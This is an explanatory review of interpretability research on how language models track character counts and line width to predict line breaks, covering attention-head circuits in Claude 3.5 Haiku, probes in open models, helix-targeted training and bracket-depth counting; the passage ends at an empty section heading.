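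The second test set the count to chosen values. In a text wrapped at 50 characters, the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and period. It does not fit, and the model predicts a newline. The researchers then subtracted the average vector for a count of 42 and added the average for another count $c$:

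$$h' = h - \mu_{42} + \mu_c.$$

The intervention set the represented character count at the last word to $c$ in three adjacent early layers, and the count at the word before it to $c - 6$ to keep the two consistent. Varying $c$ changed the model's prediction of a line break, even when only the six coordinates of the character-count subspace were changed.

This substitution meets the definition of a used variable better than the ablation does, because it replaces one count with another and keeps the vector near the curve. However, the average vector for a count of 140 comes only from documents with lines at least that long, so it may also contain some information about line width. That information is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because Gurnee and colleagues found that the model represents line width on the newline tokens, which they left unchanged. They report the substitution for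 this one prompt, so it shows that the mechanism works there but not how precisely it works across texts.

### One object, two descriptions

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten features and the curve describe the same object, one as separate parts and the other as a continuous whole. The strengths of the ten features determine a point on the curve, up to reconstruction error, and a point on the curve determines the strengths. Gurnee and colleagues expect the same to hold for other geometric structures inside models.

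Both descriptions can be correct, but the one in terms of features is needlessly complicated. If ten features represent the character count and another ten the line width, describing how an attention head compares the two takes up to a hundred interactions between pairs of features. In terms of curves, the head rotates one curve until it lines up with the other. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra complexity of the feature description a "complexity tax".

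The curve also has a drawback, because a researcher has to know which variable to plot. It is easy to label every token with its character count, but much harder to put a number on most of what a text is about.

If features are only pieces of a curve, the number of pieces might be arbitrary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes a theoretical case in which a sparse autoencoder cuts the same curve into finer pieces as its dictionary grows, and so learns far fewer distinct things than it has features. Gurnee and colleagues checked dictionaries of three sizes and found nearly the same ranges in each, including the widening, so they conclude that this problem does not arise for the character count. They did find another kind of splitting, in which three features cover roughly the same stretch, from 20 to 45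 characters. One is active at all line widths, another mainly in documents with long lines, and the third mainly near the end of the line. Because some of these features depend on more than the character count, the match between features and curve is less tidy than the ten main features suggest.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found messier representations of other quantities. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B and examined how the features represent years, days, colors and temperatures. An autoencoder could represent a curve with a few features that span all of it, or with many that each cover a short piece. The trained autoencoders fell in between, using more features than the curve's dimensions require, with considerable redundancy. Among the features for years, some responded to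 the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, while others tracked the decade.

This is compatible with the result for Haiku, which concerns another model, another layer and a quantity with a fixed starting point, the beginning of each line. But it suggests that the neat row of ten features may be a favorable case. Bhalla and colleagues also tried to find manifolds without knowing the variable in advance, by grouping features according to whether they are active together or exclude each other. The method recovered known structures such as temperature and color, and found a new one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text. They regard it as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the groups unreliable.

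## How attention heads compute the count and decide to break the line

In the aluminum text, the last line has 42 of a possible 50 characters, and the next word needs 10 more. Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues paired this prompt with another in which the atomic number is 50 instead of 13. The character count and the line width stay the same, but the next word is now "tin", which needs only 5 characters. The model writes it on the same line. So besides the count and the width, the model needs an estimate of the next word's length before it writes the word.

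To find the steps in between, the researchers computed an attribution graph, a diagram of which features raised or lowered the activation of others on one prompt. For the aluminum prompt, features for the length of the previous line and features for the position in the current line activate features for the distance to the line's end. The distance features and features for the planned word "aluminum" together activate features that predict a newline. The researchers then looked for the attention heads behind each step and studied them on other texts.

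### From token lengths to a character count

The computation starts with the length of each token, which the token's embedding vector learns to encode during training. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all tokens of each length, from one to 14 characters. The averages lie roughly on a circle in the top two PCA directions and oscillate along the third, much like the curve for the character count. The first layer also has features for short, medium and long words, with overlapping ranges. Some common tokens activate none of these features, and the researchers suspect that features specific to those tokens represent their length instead.

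An attention head then has to add the lengths up, although its output is a weighted average. Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple head that could do it. By default, the head puts all its attention on the last newline. Each token after the newline takes a fixed share $\alpha$ away from it, so after $j$ tokens the newline has a weight of $1-\alpha j$. The head copies nothing from the newline, and from every other token it copies a vector $v$ multiplied by the token's length $\ell$. Its output is

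$$(1-\alpha j)\cdot 0 + \alpha\,(\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_j)\,v = \alpha c\,v,$$

where $c$ is the character count.

Suppose the last line of the aluminum text splits into eight tokens with lengths of 7, 5, 7, 7, 3, 1, 5 and 7 characters, counting each space with the word after it. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the newline keeps a weight of 0.6 and the output is $0.05 \times 42 = 2.1$ times $v$. A head that attended equally to all nine tokens, including the newline, would output $42/9$, or about 4.7, times $v$, which reflects the tokens' average length more than their total. Because the newline takes up the leftover attention, every character adds the same amount to the output.

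This head would run out of attention after $1/\alpha$ tokens, which is 20 in the example. It would also represent the count along a straight line, with the drawbacks described in the previous section. Haiku's counting heads do attend to the newline, but each handles only part of the line. A head attends only to the newline for a certain number of tokens, which Gurnee and colleagues call $s$, and then spreads its attention over recent tokens, up to a maximum of $r$. Both $s$ and $r$ vary between heads.

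The head's attention to the newline indicates roughly how many tokens the line has. Multiplying this by the average token length, about 4 characters, gives a rough character count. While the head attends only to the newline, it contributes an estimate of about $4s$. Once it no longer attends to the newline at all, the line must have at least $s + r$ tokens, and the estimate becomes about $4(s+r)$. The head then adjusts the estimate according to whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

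Gurnee and colleagues describe this in detail for L0H1, a head in the network's first layer (layer 0). It attends to the newline for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over the previous four to eight tokens.

- While L0H1 attends to the newline, its output raises the estimates for counts from 5 to 20 and lowers those from 30 to 80. At that point the line has at most three tokens after the newline, and three tokens come to about 15 characters on average.
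- When L0H1 has stopped attending to the newline, its default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of about five characters each, including spaces. If the tokens it attends to have fewer than four characters, it raises the estimates from 10 to 35 and lowers those above 40. If they have five or more, it does the reverse.
- In between, when the head divides its attention, its output is a mixture of the two.

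At "called" in the aluminum text, eight tokens after the newline, L0H1's estimate should therefore be near its default of 40. The tokens on the line average 5.25 characters, so the correction should push the estimate up towards the true count of 42. A line of eight short tokens would get a lower estimate.

Each first-layer head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, and the curve that represents the count appears only when the outputs are added. For example, one head's output might grow along one direction between counts 0 and 20 and then stay constant, while another's grows along a different direction between 20 and 40. Their sum would move along the first direction and then turn a corner at 20. With more heads and overlapping ranges, the corners become a smooth bend. A head can't bend its inputs by itself, because for given attention weights its output is a linear combination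 of them. Heads in the next layer do write curves, but their inputs already contain the bends made by the first layer. These heads make the count more precise by combining the first layer's estimate with token lengths.

To measure how well the heads account for the count, Gurnee and colleagues added up the heads' outputs and took the count whose probe responded most strongly. This estimate had an R² of 0.93 with five heads from the first layer and 0.97 with eleven heads from the first two layers. For counts spread evenly from 1 to 150, typical errors would be roughly 11 and 7.5 characters. In the aluminum text, the next word is only 2 characters too long, so the model needs the further sharpening in later layers. The researchers left out the MLP blocks because the attention heads affect the represented count about four times as much. The R² values measure how well the heads' outputs predict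 the count, but not how removing a particular head would affect the model's line breaks.

### Line width at the newline tokens

Each newline has features for the number of characters since the previous newline, and these divide up the range much as the character count features do. Gurnee and colleagues found that the heads that measure whole lines are partly different from the ones that count along the current line. They think this is because a counting head attends by default to the most recent newline, but when the current token is itself a newline, the head has to attend to the one before it.

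One of these line-width heads has other uses. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined it on a broad range of text and found three behaviors that account for most of its activity. It attends from a newline to the previous newline, as expected. It also attends between the parts of a long word that the tokenizer has split, such as "interpret" and "ability", and between the parts of a year, such as the "1" and "776" of 1776. The tokenizer splits all years from 1000 to 1999 this way, but the head attends strongly only up to 1986, and the paper doesn't explain why. The head's queries, keys and outputs form a separate cluster for each behavior, so later layers may be able to distinguish them. Switching this head off to test the line-width measurement would also disrupt the other two behaviors.

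A newline stores the length of its own line, which is usually a little less than the limit. In the aluminum text, the two lines above the unfinished one have 49 and 47 characters. Judging by the first word of the line after each, the limit could be anything from 49 to 52. The model has to combine the lengths of several lines into one width for the document, and Gurnee and colleagues do not know how. They suggest it could use the longest line so far or an average weighted toward recent lines. The longest line would give a width of 49 here, with 7 characters remaining, while the most recent line alone would give 47, with 5 remaining. Both estimates are too low, but both lead to the right decision for both prompts, because " aluminum." needs 10 characters and " tin." needs 5. In a text where the next word nearly fits, the two estimates could lead to different decisions.

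### Boundary heads

The current token now holds the character count, and the earlier newlines hold line widths. A boundary head compares the two. Its query comes from the current token and its key from a newline, so its attention to the newline can depend on how close the count is to the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found such a head in the attribution graph. To see why it attended to the newline, they used a method from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which breaks an attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, one at each of the two tokens. The strongest feature at the newline was active when the previous line had 40 to 60 characters, and the strongest at the current token was active when the current line had 35 to 50 so far. This suggested that the head compares the two counts, and they tested the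 idea on the head's weights.

They trained 150 probes for line width, like the 150 they had trained for character count, and compared the two sets by cosine similarity. In the residual stream, the probe for a count of 42 was most similar to the probe for a width of 42, but even the highest similarities were only about 0.25. After they passed the count probes through the head's query matrix and the width probes through its key matrix, the highest similarities were close to 1, and each count probe was most similar to the probe for a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

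The boundary head therefore rotates one curve onto the other with an offset, as in the circle example of the previous section, which the researchers call twisting. Since only the difference between width and count matters, the same head detects the approaching end of a line at 42 of 50 characters and at 112 of 120. Because the count curve has ripples, the score also rises slightly at some other differences. These peaks are small in the attention weights, which depend exponentially on the score, so a score six units lower gives a weight about 400 times smaller. The method also works for other separators, such as double newlines or the vertical bars of a table. The query-key part of the head handles the distance, while the output-value part can separately copy the type of separator.

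One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters remain on the line. Gurnee and colleagues found that the output of the head they call boundary head 0 is nearly the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17. This can happen in an idealized head whose attention to the newline peaks at 11 characters remaining and falls off equally on both sides. Its attention is the same at 5 and 17 because both are 6 away from the peak, and its output can't separate them either because it varies along little more than a single direction. The same head's output would not distinguish the 8 characters remaining in the aluminum text from 14, although " aluminum." fits in 14 characters and not in 8.

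Another head with its peak at 5 would resolve this, because it would respond more strongly at 8 than at 14. Haiku's boundary heads complement each other in a similar way. The output of head 0 changes most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. Head 1 changes most between 10 and 20, and head 2 between 5 and 15. Each head's output alone is nearly a straight line, but together the outputs trace a curve in two dimensions on which the numbers of characters remaining are evenly spaced. These two dimensions account for 92% of the variance among the average vectors for different numbers of characters remaining. Gurnee and colleagues compare the arrangement to stereoscopic vision, though the heads usually come in groups of about three rather than pairs. Several layers have such groups. After finding one boundary head, they predicted others, because one head could not have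 produced a curved output.

To test whether the model uses this result, the researchers repeated the two interventions they had made on the character count. Removing the two-dimensional subspace again substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a newline. Replacing the model's representation of the characters remaining in the aluminum text with other values changed the probability of a newline. The replacement test again covers only one prompt, but the comparison is the best-supported step of the circuit because the head's weights show how it could compute the difference for any line width, and the intervention shows that later layers respond to that difference.

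There is less evidence for this kind of twisting in other models. T-Tech's study of open models covers probes and features but not boundary heads. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied brackets, indentation, tables and the size of numbers in two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B. For each head, they measured how much the query matrix changes the distances between the average vectors for different values. They found a strong change that also kept the values in order only for indentation in Qwen3-4B. But their measure follows one quantity at a time, so it wouldn't show whether a head lines up one quantity with another, as a boundary head does.

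### Comparing the space left with the next word

About a third of the way through the network, features are active when the end of the line is near, whatever the next word is. Features that take the next word into account appear later. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, the most influential feature is a late one that is active when the next word would go past the line width. It makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Its two strongest inputs are a feature that promotes the word "aluminum" and a feature for the approaching end of the line.

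Gurnee and colleagues call this a break predictor. They also found break suppressors, which are active when the next word only just fits and make a newline less likely. Some features of both kinds lower the probability of long tokens in general. This helps when the model's predicted next word is wrong, because any word that continues the line has to be short enough to fit.

To see how a feature can make this comparison, the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors about 90% of the way through the network, once for each number of characters remaining and once for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately. So if characters remaining ($r$) runs along a horizontal axis, the length of the next word ($\ell$) runs along a vertical one. The aluminum prompt is at the point (8, 10) and the tin prompt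 at (8, 5). The line has to break when

$$r - \ell < 0,$$

which is true of every point above the diagonal. The difference is −2 for aluminum and 3 for tin. In the model's higher-dimensional space, a plane does the work of the diagonal, and a single neuron or feature can detect on which side of a plane a vector lies.

If the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word increased along the same direction, the model would have only their sum. It could not distinguish 8 characters remaining and a 10-character word from 10 characters remaining and an 8-character word, although only the first case requires a line break.

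The researchers applied the plane that separates the averages to individual tokens in real text, where it predicted whether the next token should be a newline with an AUC of 0.91. This means that for a random place where the line should break and another where it should not, the plane ranks the two correctly 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some errors come from reducing the problem to three dimensions, and others from places where the model expected the wrong word. The experiment shows that the decision is easy to read from the late layers. The attribution graph suggests that the model also makes the decision this way, but the researchers did not test this by moving vectors across the plane.

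Haiku seems to rely mainly on the length of its most likely next word. Gurnee and colleagues had also considered a more general mechanism, in which the model would give the newline the probability of every word that is too long. The words that fit would then keep their probabilities relative to each other, but the model's predictions near the end of a line were quite different from its predictions for the same text without newlines. It remains unclear how Haiku handles several likely words of different lengths, or words that span several tokens, where the length of the next token is not enough to tell whether the word fits. Gurnee and colleagues also did not study how the model allows for errors in its own count, or how it adapts when the line width changes partway through a document.

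After the break, the unused space still helps predict the next word. The line ended with 8 characters to spare, so the next word must have at least 8 letters, because a shorter one would have fitted along with the space before it. "Aluminum" has exactly 8. Gurnee and colleagues found features on the newline for how much space was left, which could help the model rule out short words at the start of the next line.

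A more accurate count should lead to better line breaks. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the count directly in Llama-3.1-8B, whose predicted breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average. Ordinary fine-tuning on wrapped text reduced this error to 4.6 characters. Training the original model only to bring its internal representation of the count closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks, reduced it to 7.3. This supports the view that the count matters to the decision. But copying the improved count representation into the original model did not reproduce the improvement, so the training must also have changed something outside the coordinates it targeted.

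The errors of the two training methods differed most when the text contained only one to three earlier lines. With five or more, they were within about 0.4 characters of each other. This may be because a short text gives little evidence of the line width, and the geometric training improved the count without training the model to infer the width.

### An illusion for a language model

If the model finds the start of a line by attending to a newline, another token that attracts the same heads should disrupt the count. Gurnee and colleagues looked for such a token by checking what the counting heads do in other kinds of text. In diffs, which list the changes between two versions of a program, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to the marker "@@" instead. The marker comes before the line numbers of a changed passage, so it can make sense to start counting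 there.

The researchers then inserted "@@" into the aluminum text, where it has no such meaning, while keeping the line lengths the same. The heads now split their attention between the previous newline and the marker, and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a newline. A head that starts measuring from a marker in the middle of a line would underestimate the line's width. If the measured width fell below the current count of 42, the boundary heads would no longer find a match, because they respond to counts just below the width. This would explain the result, but Gurnee and colleagues did not trace the error through the later steps.

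Any odd pair of characters might confuse the model, so the researchers tried 180 pairs in the same two places. Half of the pairs repeated a single character, but repetition made no clear difference. Most pairs had a moderate effect, and the newline usually remained the most likely next token. A few, including "@@", ">>", "}}" and "||", reduced its probability much more, and most of these look like code or separators. The pairs that drew more attention away from the newlines also tended to disrupt the prediction more. This correlation fits the account of how the heads count, though the characters could also affect the model in other ways. The researchers had chosen "@@" because of what they had seen the heads do, and it was one of the few pairs with a large effect.

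The error also appears when the model has to compare lengths explicitly. Gurnee and colleagues gave it two lines and asked which was shorter. Inserting "@@" into one of them could change the answer, whichever order the options came in. If the text after the marker was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line, as would be expected if it measured from the marker instead of from the beginning of the line. The researchers compare the effect to illusions in which arrowheads at the ends of a line change how long it looks to people. They do not claim that the mechanisms are the same, but suggest that in both cases a usually helpful cue leads to a wrong estimate where it does not apply.

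## Whether other models count characters in the same way

Anthropic has not released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on that model. They can look for the same mechanism in open models, and T-Tech did so in February 2026 with the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The team wrapped 1,000 web documents without newlines at 150 characters, then checked whether each model's most likely next token was a newline where a line should end. Some tokenizers merge a newline with neighboring characters, so T-Tech counted any token containing a newline. The team also trained linear probes at every layer to predict the character count.

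| Model | Newline accuracy | Best probe (R²) | Layer of best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% (four sizes) | 0.36 | 6 |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 0.74 | 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 | 6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 | 11 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64–75% (whole family) | 0.49 | 18 |

Size alone does not explain these results. The largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, has an accuracy of 19.7%, while Pythia-410m, with about a quarter as many parameters, reaches 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that the training data explains the difference. This is plausible because Pythia's training data includes source code, emails and court opinions, which often have fixed line widths, while GPT-2's consists of web pages. But the two families also differ in their tokenizers and position encodings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

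The accuracy figures cover only the places where a line should end. A model that predicted a newline after every word would score 100%, so the figures do not measure how often a model breaks a line too early.

### Where the count is readable

In Haiku, a linear probe already had an R² of 0.985 after layer 1. In the open models, the best probe was never in the first two layers, and none had an R² above 0.87. The difference in layers may matter less than it seems, because Pythia-160m has 12 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so layer numbers aren't directly comparable. Gurnee and colleagues also found that Haiku's estimate keeps improving after layer 1.

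Models with better probe results are not consistently better at line breaking. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the larger model predicts newlines far more often. Gemma-3-4B has one of the worst probe results, yet every Gemma-3 model that T-Tech tested reached at least 63.9%. The shape of the representation may explain this. If a model spread its counts evenly around a full circle, the best linear probe would have an R² of only $6/\pi^2$, or about 0.61, even if the model kept every count distinct. T-Tech describes the probe results as correlational.

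The team also searched public sparse autoencoders for features whose average activation varies strongly with the count. In Llama-3.1-8B, one such feature peaks near 62 characters, and one in Gemma-2-9B peaks near 69. The peaks of the top 20 features in each model cover almost the whole line, much like those of Haiku's ten features. Another language model had already labeled these features based on texts that activate them. T-Tech found that the labels often sound plausible but omit the feature's role in tracking position, so a researcher who searched the labels for "position in line" could overlook these features.

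### What the shape of a curve can show

T-Tech averaged the residual stream for each character count and applied PCA, as Gurnee and colleagues had done. The stronger models gave smooth curves that look like part of a helix. To measure the rotation, the team plotted the top two PCA coordinates as a point for each count, computed the point's angle around the origin and fitted a straight line to the angles. The slope of the line corresponds to one full turn every 154.7 characters in Llama-3.1-8B, 154.2 in Qwen3-8B and 155.1 in Gemma-2-9B.

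The models agree even though three companies trained them on different data. But the lines were 150 characters long in every case, and T-Tech points out that the period matches this length. PCA alone could have produced this match. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain Shinn's finding in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) that PCA tends to return waves when data change smoothly over time or space, even if nothing in the data oscillates. Both papers are about neuroscience, so applying their point to character counts is an inference.

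A simple case shows how far the inference goes. Suppose that a model's vectors for two counts are similar when the counts are close and less similar when they are further apart, and that this is all there is to the representation. Rescale the position in the line to a number $x$ between −1 and 1. The top two PCA coordinates are then roughly half a wave and one whole wave:

$$\text{PC}_1 = \sin\frac{\pi x}{2}, \qquad \text{PC}_2 = \cos \pi x.$$

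Karkada and colleagues derive waves much like these for word embeddings of quantities with two ends, such as years. Plotting the two coordinates against each other gives an arch that runs from the lower left, over the top, to the lower right, covering 270 degrees around the center of the plot. T-Tech's procedure, applied to this arch, would give a period of about 170 characters per full turn, and the straight line would fit the angles with an R² of about 0.99. If the end of a line also resembled its beginning, the arch would close into a circle and the period would be exactly 150 characters. The measured period of 155 lies between these two values.

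The match with the simple case isn't exact. Todd and colleagues, who repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B, describe two coordinates that rotate and a third that rises almost steadily, whereas in the arch the first coordinate rises. Still, T-Tech measured an average turn of 1.94 degrees per character in this model, which adds up to only about 290 degrees over the whole line. The curve therefore stops before completing one turn, and a period of 155 characters is an extrapolation.

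Todd and colleagues also looked at longer lines. A counter with a true period of 155 should go around again between 155 and 310 characters, but the curve did not. The share of variance that an ideal helix explained fell from 0.69 for counts of 20 to 150 to 0.18 for counts of 20 to 300, as expected if the period came from the length of the lines. But the researchers had fitted the helix directions on counts up to 150, and those directions may not work outside that range. Wrapping the text at 80 characters and repeating the fit would be a cleaner test. If the arch explanation is right, the period should be about 90, while a period that belonged to the model would stay at 155.

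The curve is still real. The averages lie where PCA places them, and they could not form a smooth, ordered curve if the residual stream held no information about the count. Karkada and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain why such curves arise. But the plot cannot establish that the model contains an oscillation with a particular period, or that it computes by rotating along the curve. The ripples in the similarity between counts are also weak evidence for either claim, because they appear whenever many ordered points have to fit into a few dimensions.

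### Evidence that does not depend on the plot

This doubt does not apply to interventions, because they measure a change in the output. Todd and colleagues removed the top three PCA directions from layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B. For text wrapped at 150 characters, the average distance between the predicted break and the right place rose from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random directions made no difference. PCA was used only to select the directions, and smooth data alone would not make the model break lines in the wrong places. Bassi and Tomar also combined PCA with ablation in their study of other ordered quantities. The doubt does not apply to the Haiku experiment that substituted one count for another either, because it also measured a change in the output.

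The smoothness of the probes for character count and line width also can't explain how Haiku's boundary heads align them. The probes are the same for every head, yet one boundary head's weights line them up at a fixed offset, while those of a random head in the same layer do not.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) describes the closest parallel in an open model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct prompts with several random strings of letters and digits, all of the same length. The model has to infer that length from the earlier strings, much as it infers a line width from earlier lines. In one experiment, the first two strings had 30, 40 or 50 characters. The researchers replaced the model's internal vectors at the marks that close these strings with vectors from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model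 then predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. So the model stores the string length at the closing marks, as Haiku stores line width at newlines, and uses it to predict where the next string ends.

Dunefsky and colleagues then compared the keys at the closing marks with the queries inside the third string. In two of the three heads they identified, the best match occurs where the current position equals the stored length. In the third head, earlier positions match longer lengths. The researchers conclude, partly from PCA plots and ripples, that the model has the same geometry as Haiku. The plots and ripples are weak evidence, but the matching of positions to lengths does not depend on them. Two of the three authors also worked on the Haiku study, so a test by another group would add to the evidence.

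### Training a model towards a helix

Todd and colleagues nearly halved the line-breaking error of Llama-3.1-8B by training its internal count towards an ideal helix. They did this with small additions to the weights of the first six layers. They used probes to define three directions at layer 5 and gave each character count $v$ a target position along them:

$$u_v = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{155},\ \frac{v}{155}\right).$$

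Training moved the average vector for each count towards its target and narrowed the spread around the average. The training texts were 20 to 150 characters wide, and the test texts were up to 300 characters wide.

The improvement could suggest that the helix is what the model needs, but the researchers' controls show that most of it came from something simpler:

| Training target | Error in characters |
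|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.5 |
| Ideal helix, probe directions | 7.3 |
| The count itself, along one direction | 7.9 |
| Circle only | 8.2 |
| Evenly spaced points on a line | 8.4 |
| The model's own averages, enlarged | 9.0 |
| Ideal helix, random directions | 10.6 |
| Ideal helix, top three PCA directions | 13.2 |
| Correct next tokens (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.6 |

The shape of the target matters little for line breaking. Training one probe to read out the right number achieved about 90% of the helix's improvement, and the helix added 0.6 characters to that. Shape matters much more in the same paper's other task, which asks what month comes a given number of months after another. With ideal circles, 73.3% of answers were correct, compared with 60.5% with a straight line.

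Ordinary fine-tuning also showed that a model can become much better at breaking lines without its helix becoming much closer to ideal. It reduced the error most, but the share of variance that an ideal helix explains rose only from 0.69 to 0.73. Geometric training raised that share to 0.93 but left a larger error.

The choice of directions is harder to explain. Removing the top three PCA directions does the most damage, but training towards an ideal helix in those directions barely helped. The same training worked best in the probe directions, even though removing them had little effect at the widths used in training and mattered only for longer lines.

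Part of the answer may be that the training also changed the representation outside the three trained coordinates, which on their own reduced the original model's error only to 12.9 characters. To recover 68% of the improvement at layer 5, the researchers had to copy 1,024 of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. In later layers, copying 64 dimensions recovered about as much. The geometric training also slightly lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.4% to 62.5%, and on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K from 52.5% to 49.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed either score.

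### How the count forms during training

All the models discussed so far were fully trained before anyone looked for the count. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, followed a small transformer as it learned to break synthetic text into lines of one fixed width. Its line-breaking predictions became accurate over a short period, called a phase change, and an ordered curve for the character count emerged at the same time.

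Chaudhari also removed the character-count subspace at different stages of training. Early on, this had no effect. As the curve approached its final shape, removing the subspace raised the model's loss by increasing amounts and suppressed its newline predictions. The early result is less informative, because a model that can't yet predict line breaks can't lose that ability. But the growing effect connects the curve to newline prediction, which PCA plots alone could not have done.

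During the transition, updates to the attention weights were low-rank, meaning that they were concentrated in a few directions, and the loss briefly curved downwards along one direction. Chaudhari interprets this as the escape from a saddle point, where the loss is nearly flat and training makes little progress until the weights start moving in a direction that lowers the loss. Starting with smaller random weights made the transition slower.

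Because the line width never changed, this model could store the limit in its weights. It did not need to infer a width from earlier lines or compare two curves, so the experiment shows how a character count can form but not how boundary heads form.

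## Bracket depth, indentation and table position

Bracket depth is the number of brackets still open. It rises with each opening bracket and falls with each closing one, whereas a character count only rises until a newline resets it. In the code "f(a[0], b)", the depth is 1 after the opening parenthesis, 2 after the opening square bracket, and 1 again after the square bracket closes. To continue such code, a model needs to know whether any bracket is still open and, if there are several kinds, which kind to close next.

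Researchers study this problem with Dyck languages, which are sets of strings of correctly matched brackets. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket and Dyck-2 has two. For example, Dyck-2 contains "([])" but not "([)]". Some versions limit the nesting depth to a maximum, $D$. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) argues that this limit is more realistic, since natural sentences rarely embed one clause in the middle of another more than three levels deep.

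### Counting with plus one and minus one

A single attention head can count depth by averaging. The head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and copies +1 from each opening bracket and −1 from each closing bracket. These contributions add up to the depth $d$, so at position $i$ the head's output is $d/i$. For the string "(()(()", this gives:

| Token | ( | ( | ) | ( | ( | ) |
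|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Head's output | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.33 |

The output is the same at the third and sixth tokens, although the depth is 1 at one and 2 at the other. Yao and colleagues use normalization to cancel the division. Suppose the model also has the number $(D+2-d)/i$. Both numbers contain the factor $1/i$, so rescaling the pair to length 1 removes it. The result is a point on a circle at the angle

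$$\theta(d) = \arctan\frac{d}{D+2-d},$$

which depends only on the depth. If $D$ is 10, depth 2 lies at about 11 degrees and depth 3 at about 18, wherever they occur in the text.

This works only if the head's output is precise enough, because the averages for different depths get closer together as the text grows. In a string of brackets, any two possible depths at the same position differ by at least 2. At position 1,000, depths of 2 and 4 give outputs of 0.002 and 0.004. A head that stored its output to ten binary places, in steps of about 0.001, could distinguish depths that differ by 2 up to about position 2,000, and each additional binary place would double that range. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal likewise conclude in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020) that the usable length grows exponentially with the number of bits.

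A string of brackets is balanced if its depth ends at zero and never drops below zero. The string "())(" ends at zero but is unbalanced, because its third bracket has no opening bracket to match. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) defines C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the earlier tokens that meet a condition and compare the counts, and shows how to turn these programs into transformers. A program for Dyck-1 can count opening and closing brackets, mark every position where the closing ones outnumber the opening ones, and accept the string if it has no marks and the two totals are equal.

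According to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers with fixed numerical precision are equivalent to a fragment of C-RASP that allows only positive coefficients. A program in this fragment can test whether a text has at least three opening brackets, but it cannot subtract the number of closing brackets from the number of opening brackets in texts of unlimited length.

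### Finding the bracket to close

To reject "([)]", a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Separate counters for each type of bracket would accept the string, because it has one opening and one closing bracket of each type. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) lists it as valid in Shuffle-2, a language in which each type only has to balance separately.

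Depth makes this possible. In "([]{()", the depths after each token are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and 2. The current depth is 2, and two opening brackets brought the depth to 2, namely "[" and "{". The later one is "{", so the next closing bracket must be "}". The second layer of Yao and colleagues' construction follows this rule. If $\mathbf d_i$ is the point on the circle for the depth at position $i$, $o_j$ is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and $n$ is the length of the text, position $i$ gives position $j$ a score of

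$$20D^2\,(\mathbf d_i \cdot \mathbf d_j) + 2o_j + \frac{j}{n}.$$

The first term favors tokens at the same depth, the second favors opening brackets, and the third favors the latest of those that remain. The limit on depth matters because all the depths must fit within a quarter of a circle. A larger $D$ puts them closer together, so the first term has to magnify their differences more.

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019), Michael Hahn proved that a transformer whose heads each attend to a single token cannot recognize balanced brackets of unlimited depth, even with only one type of bracket. When heads spread their attention over many tokens, changing one bracket among $n$ may change the output by only about $1/n$, although that bracket can decide whether the whole string is balanced. Yao and colleagues avoid this problem partly by using normalization,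 which can magnify small differences.

Yao and colleagues also trained small transformers on strings with eight bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The training strings had up to 700 tokens and the test strings up to 1,400. Models that received each position as a single number, proportional to the position, chose closing brackets almost perfectly on the longer strings, but models with learned position vectors or sine waves did not. So a transformer can learn the task, but this doesn't establish that it learns Yao and colleagues' algorithm.

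### Why attention patterns can mislead

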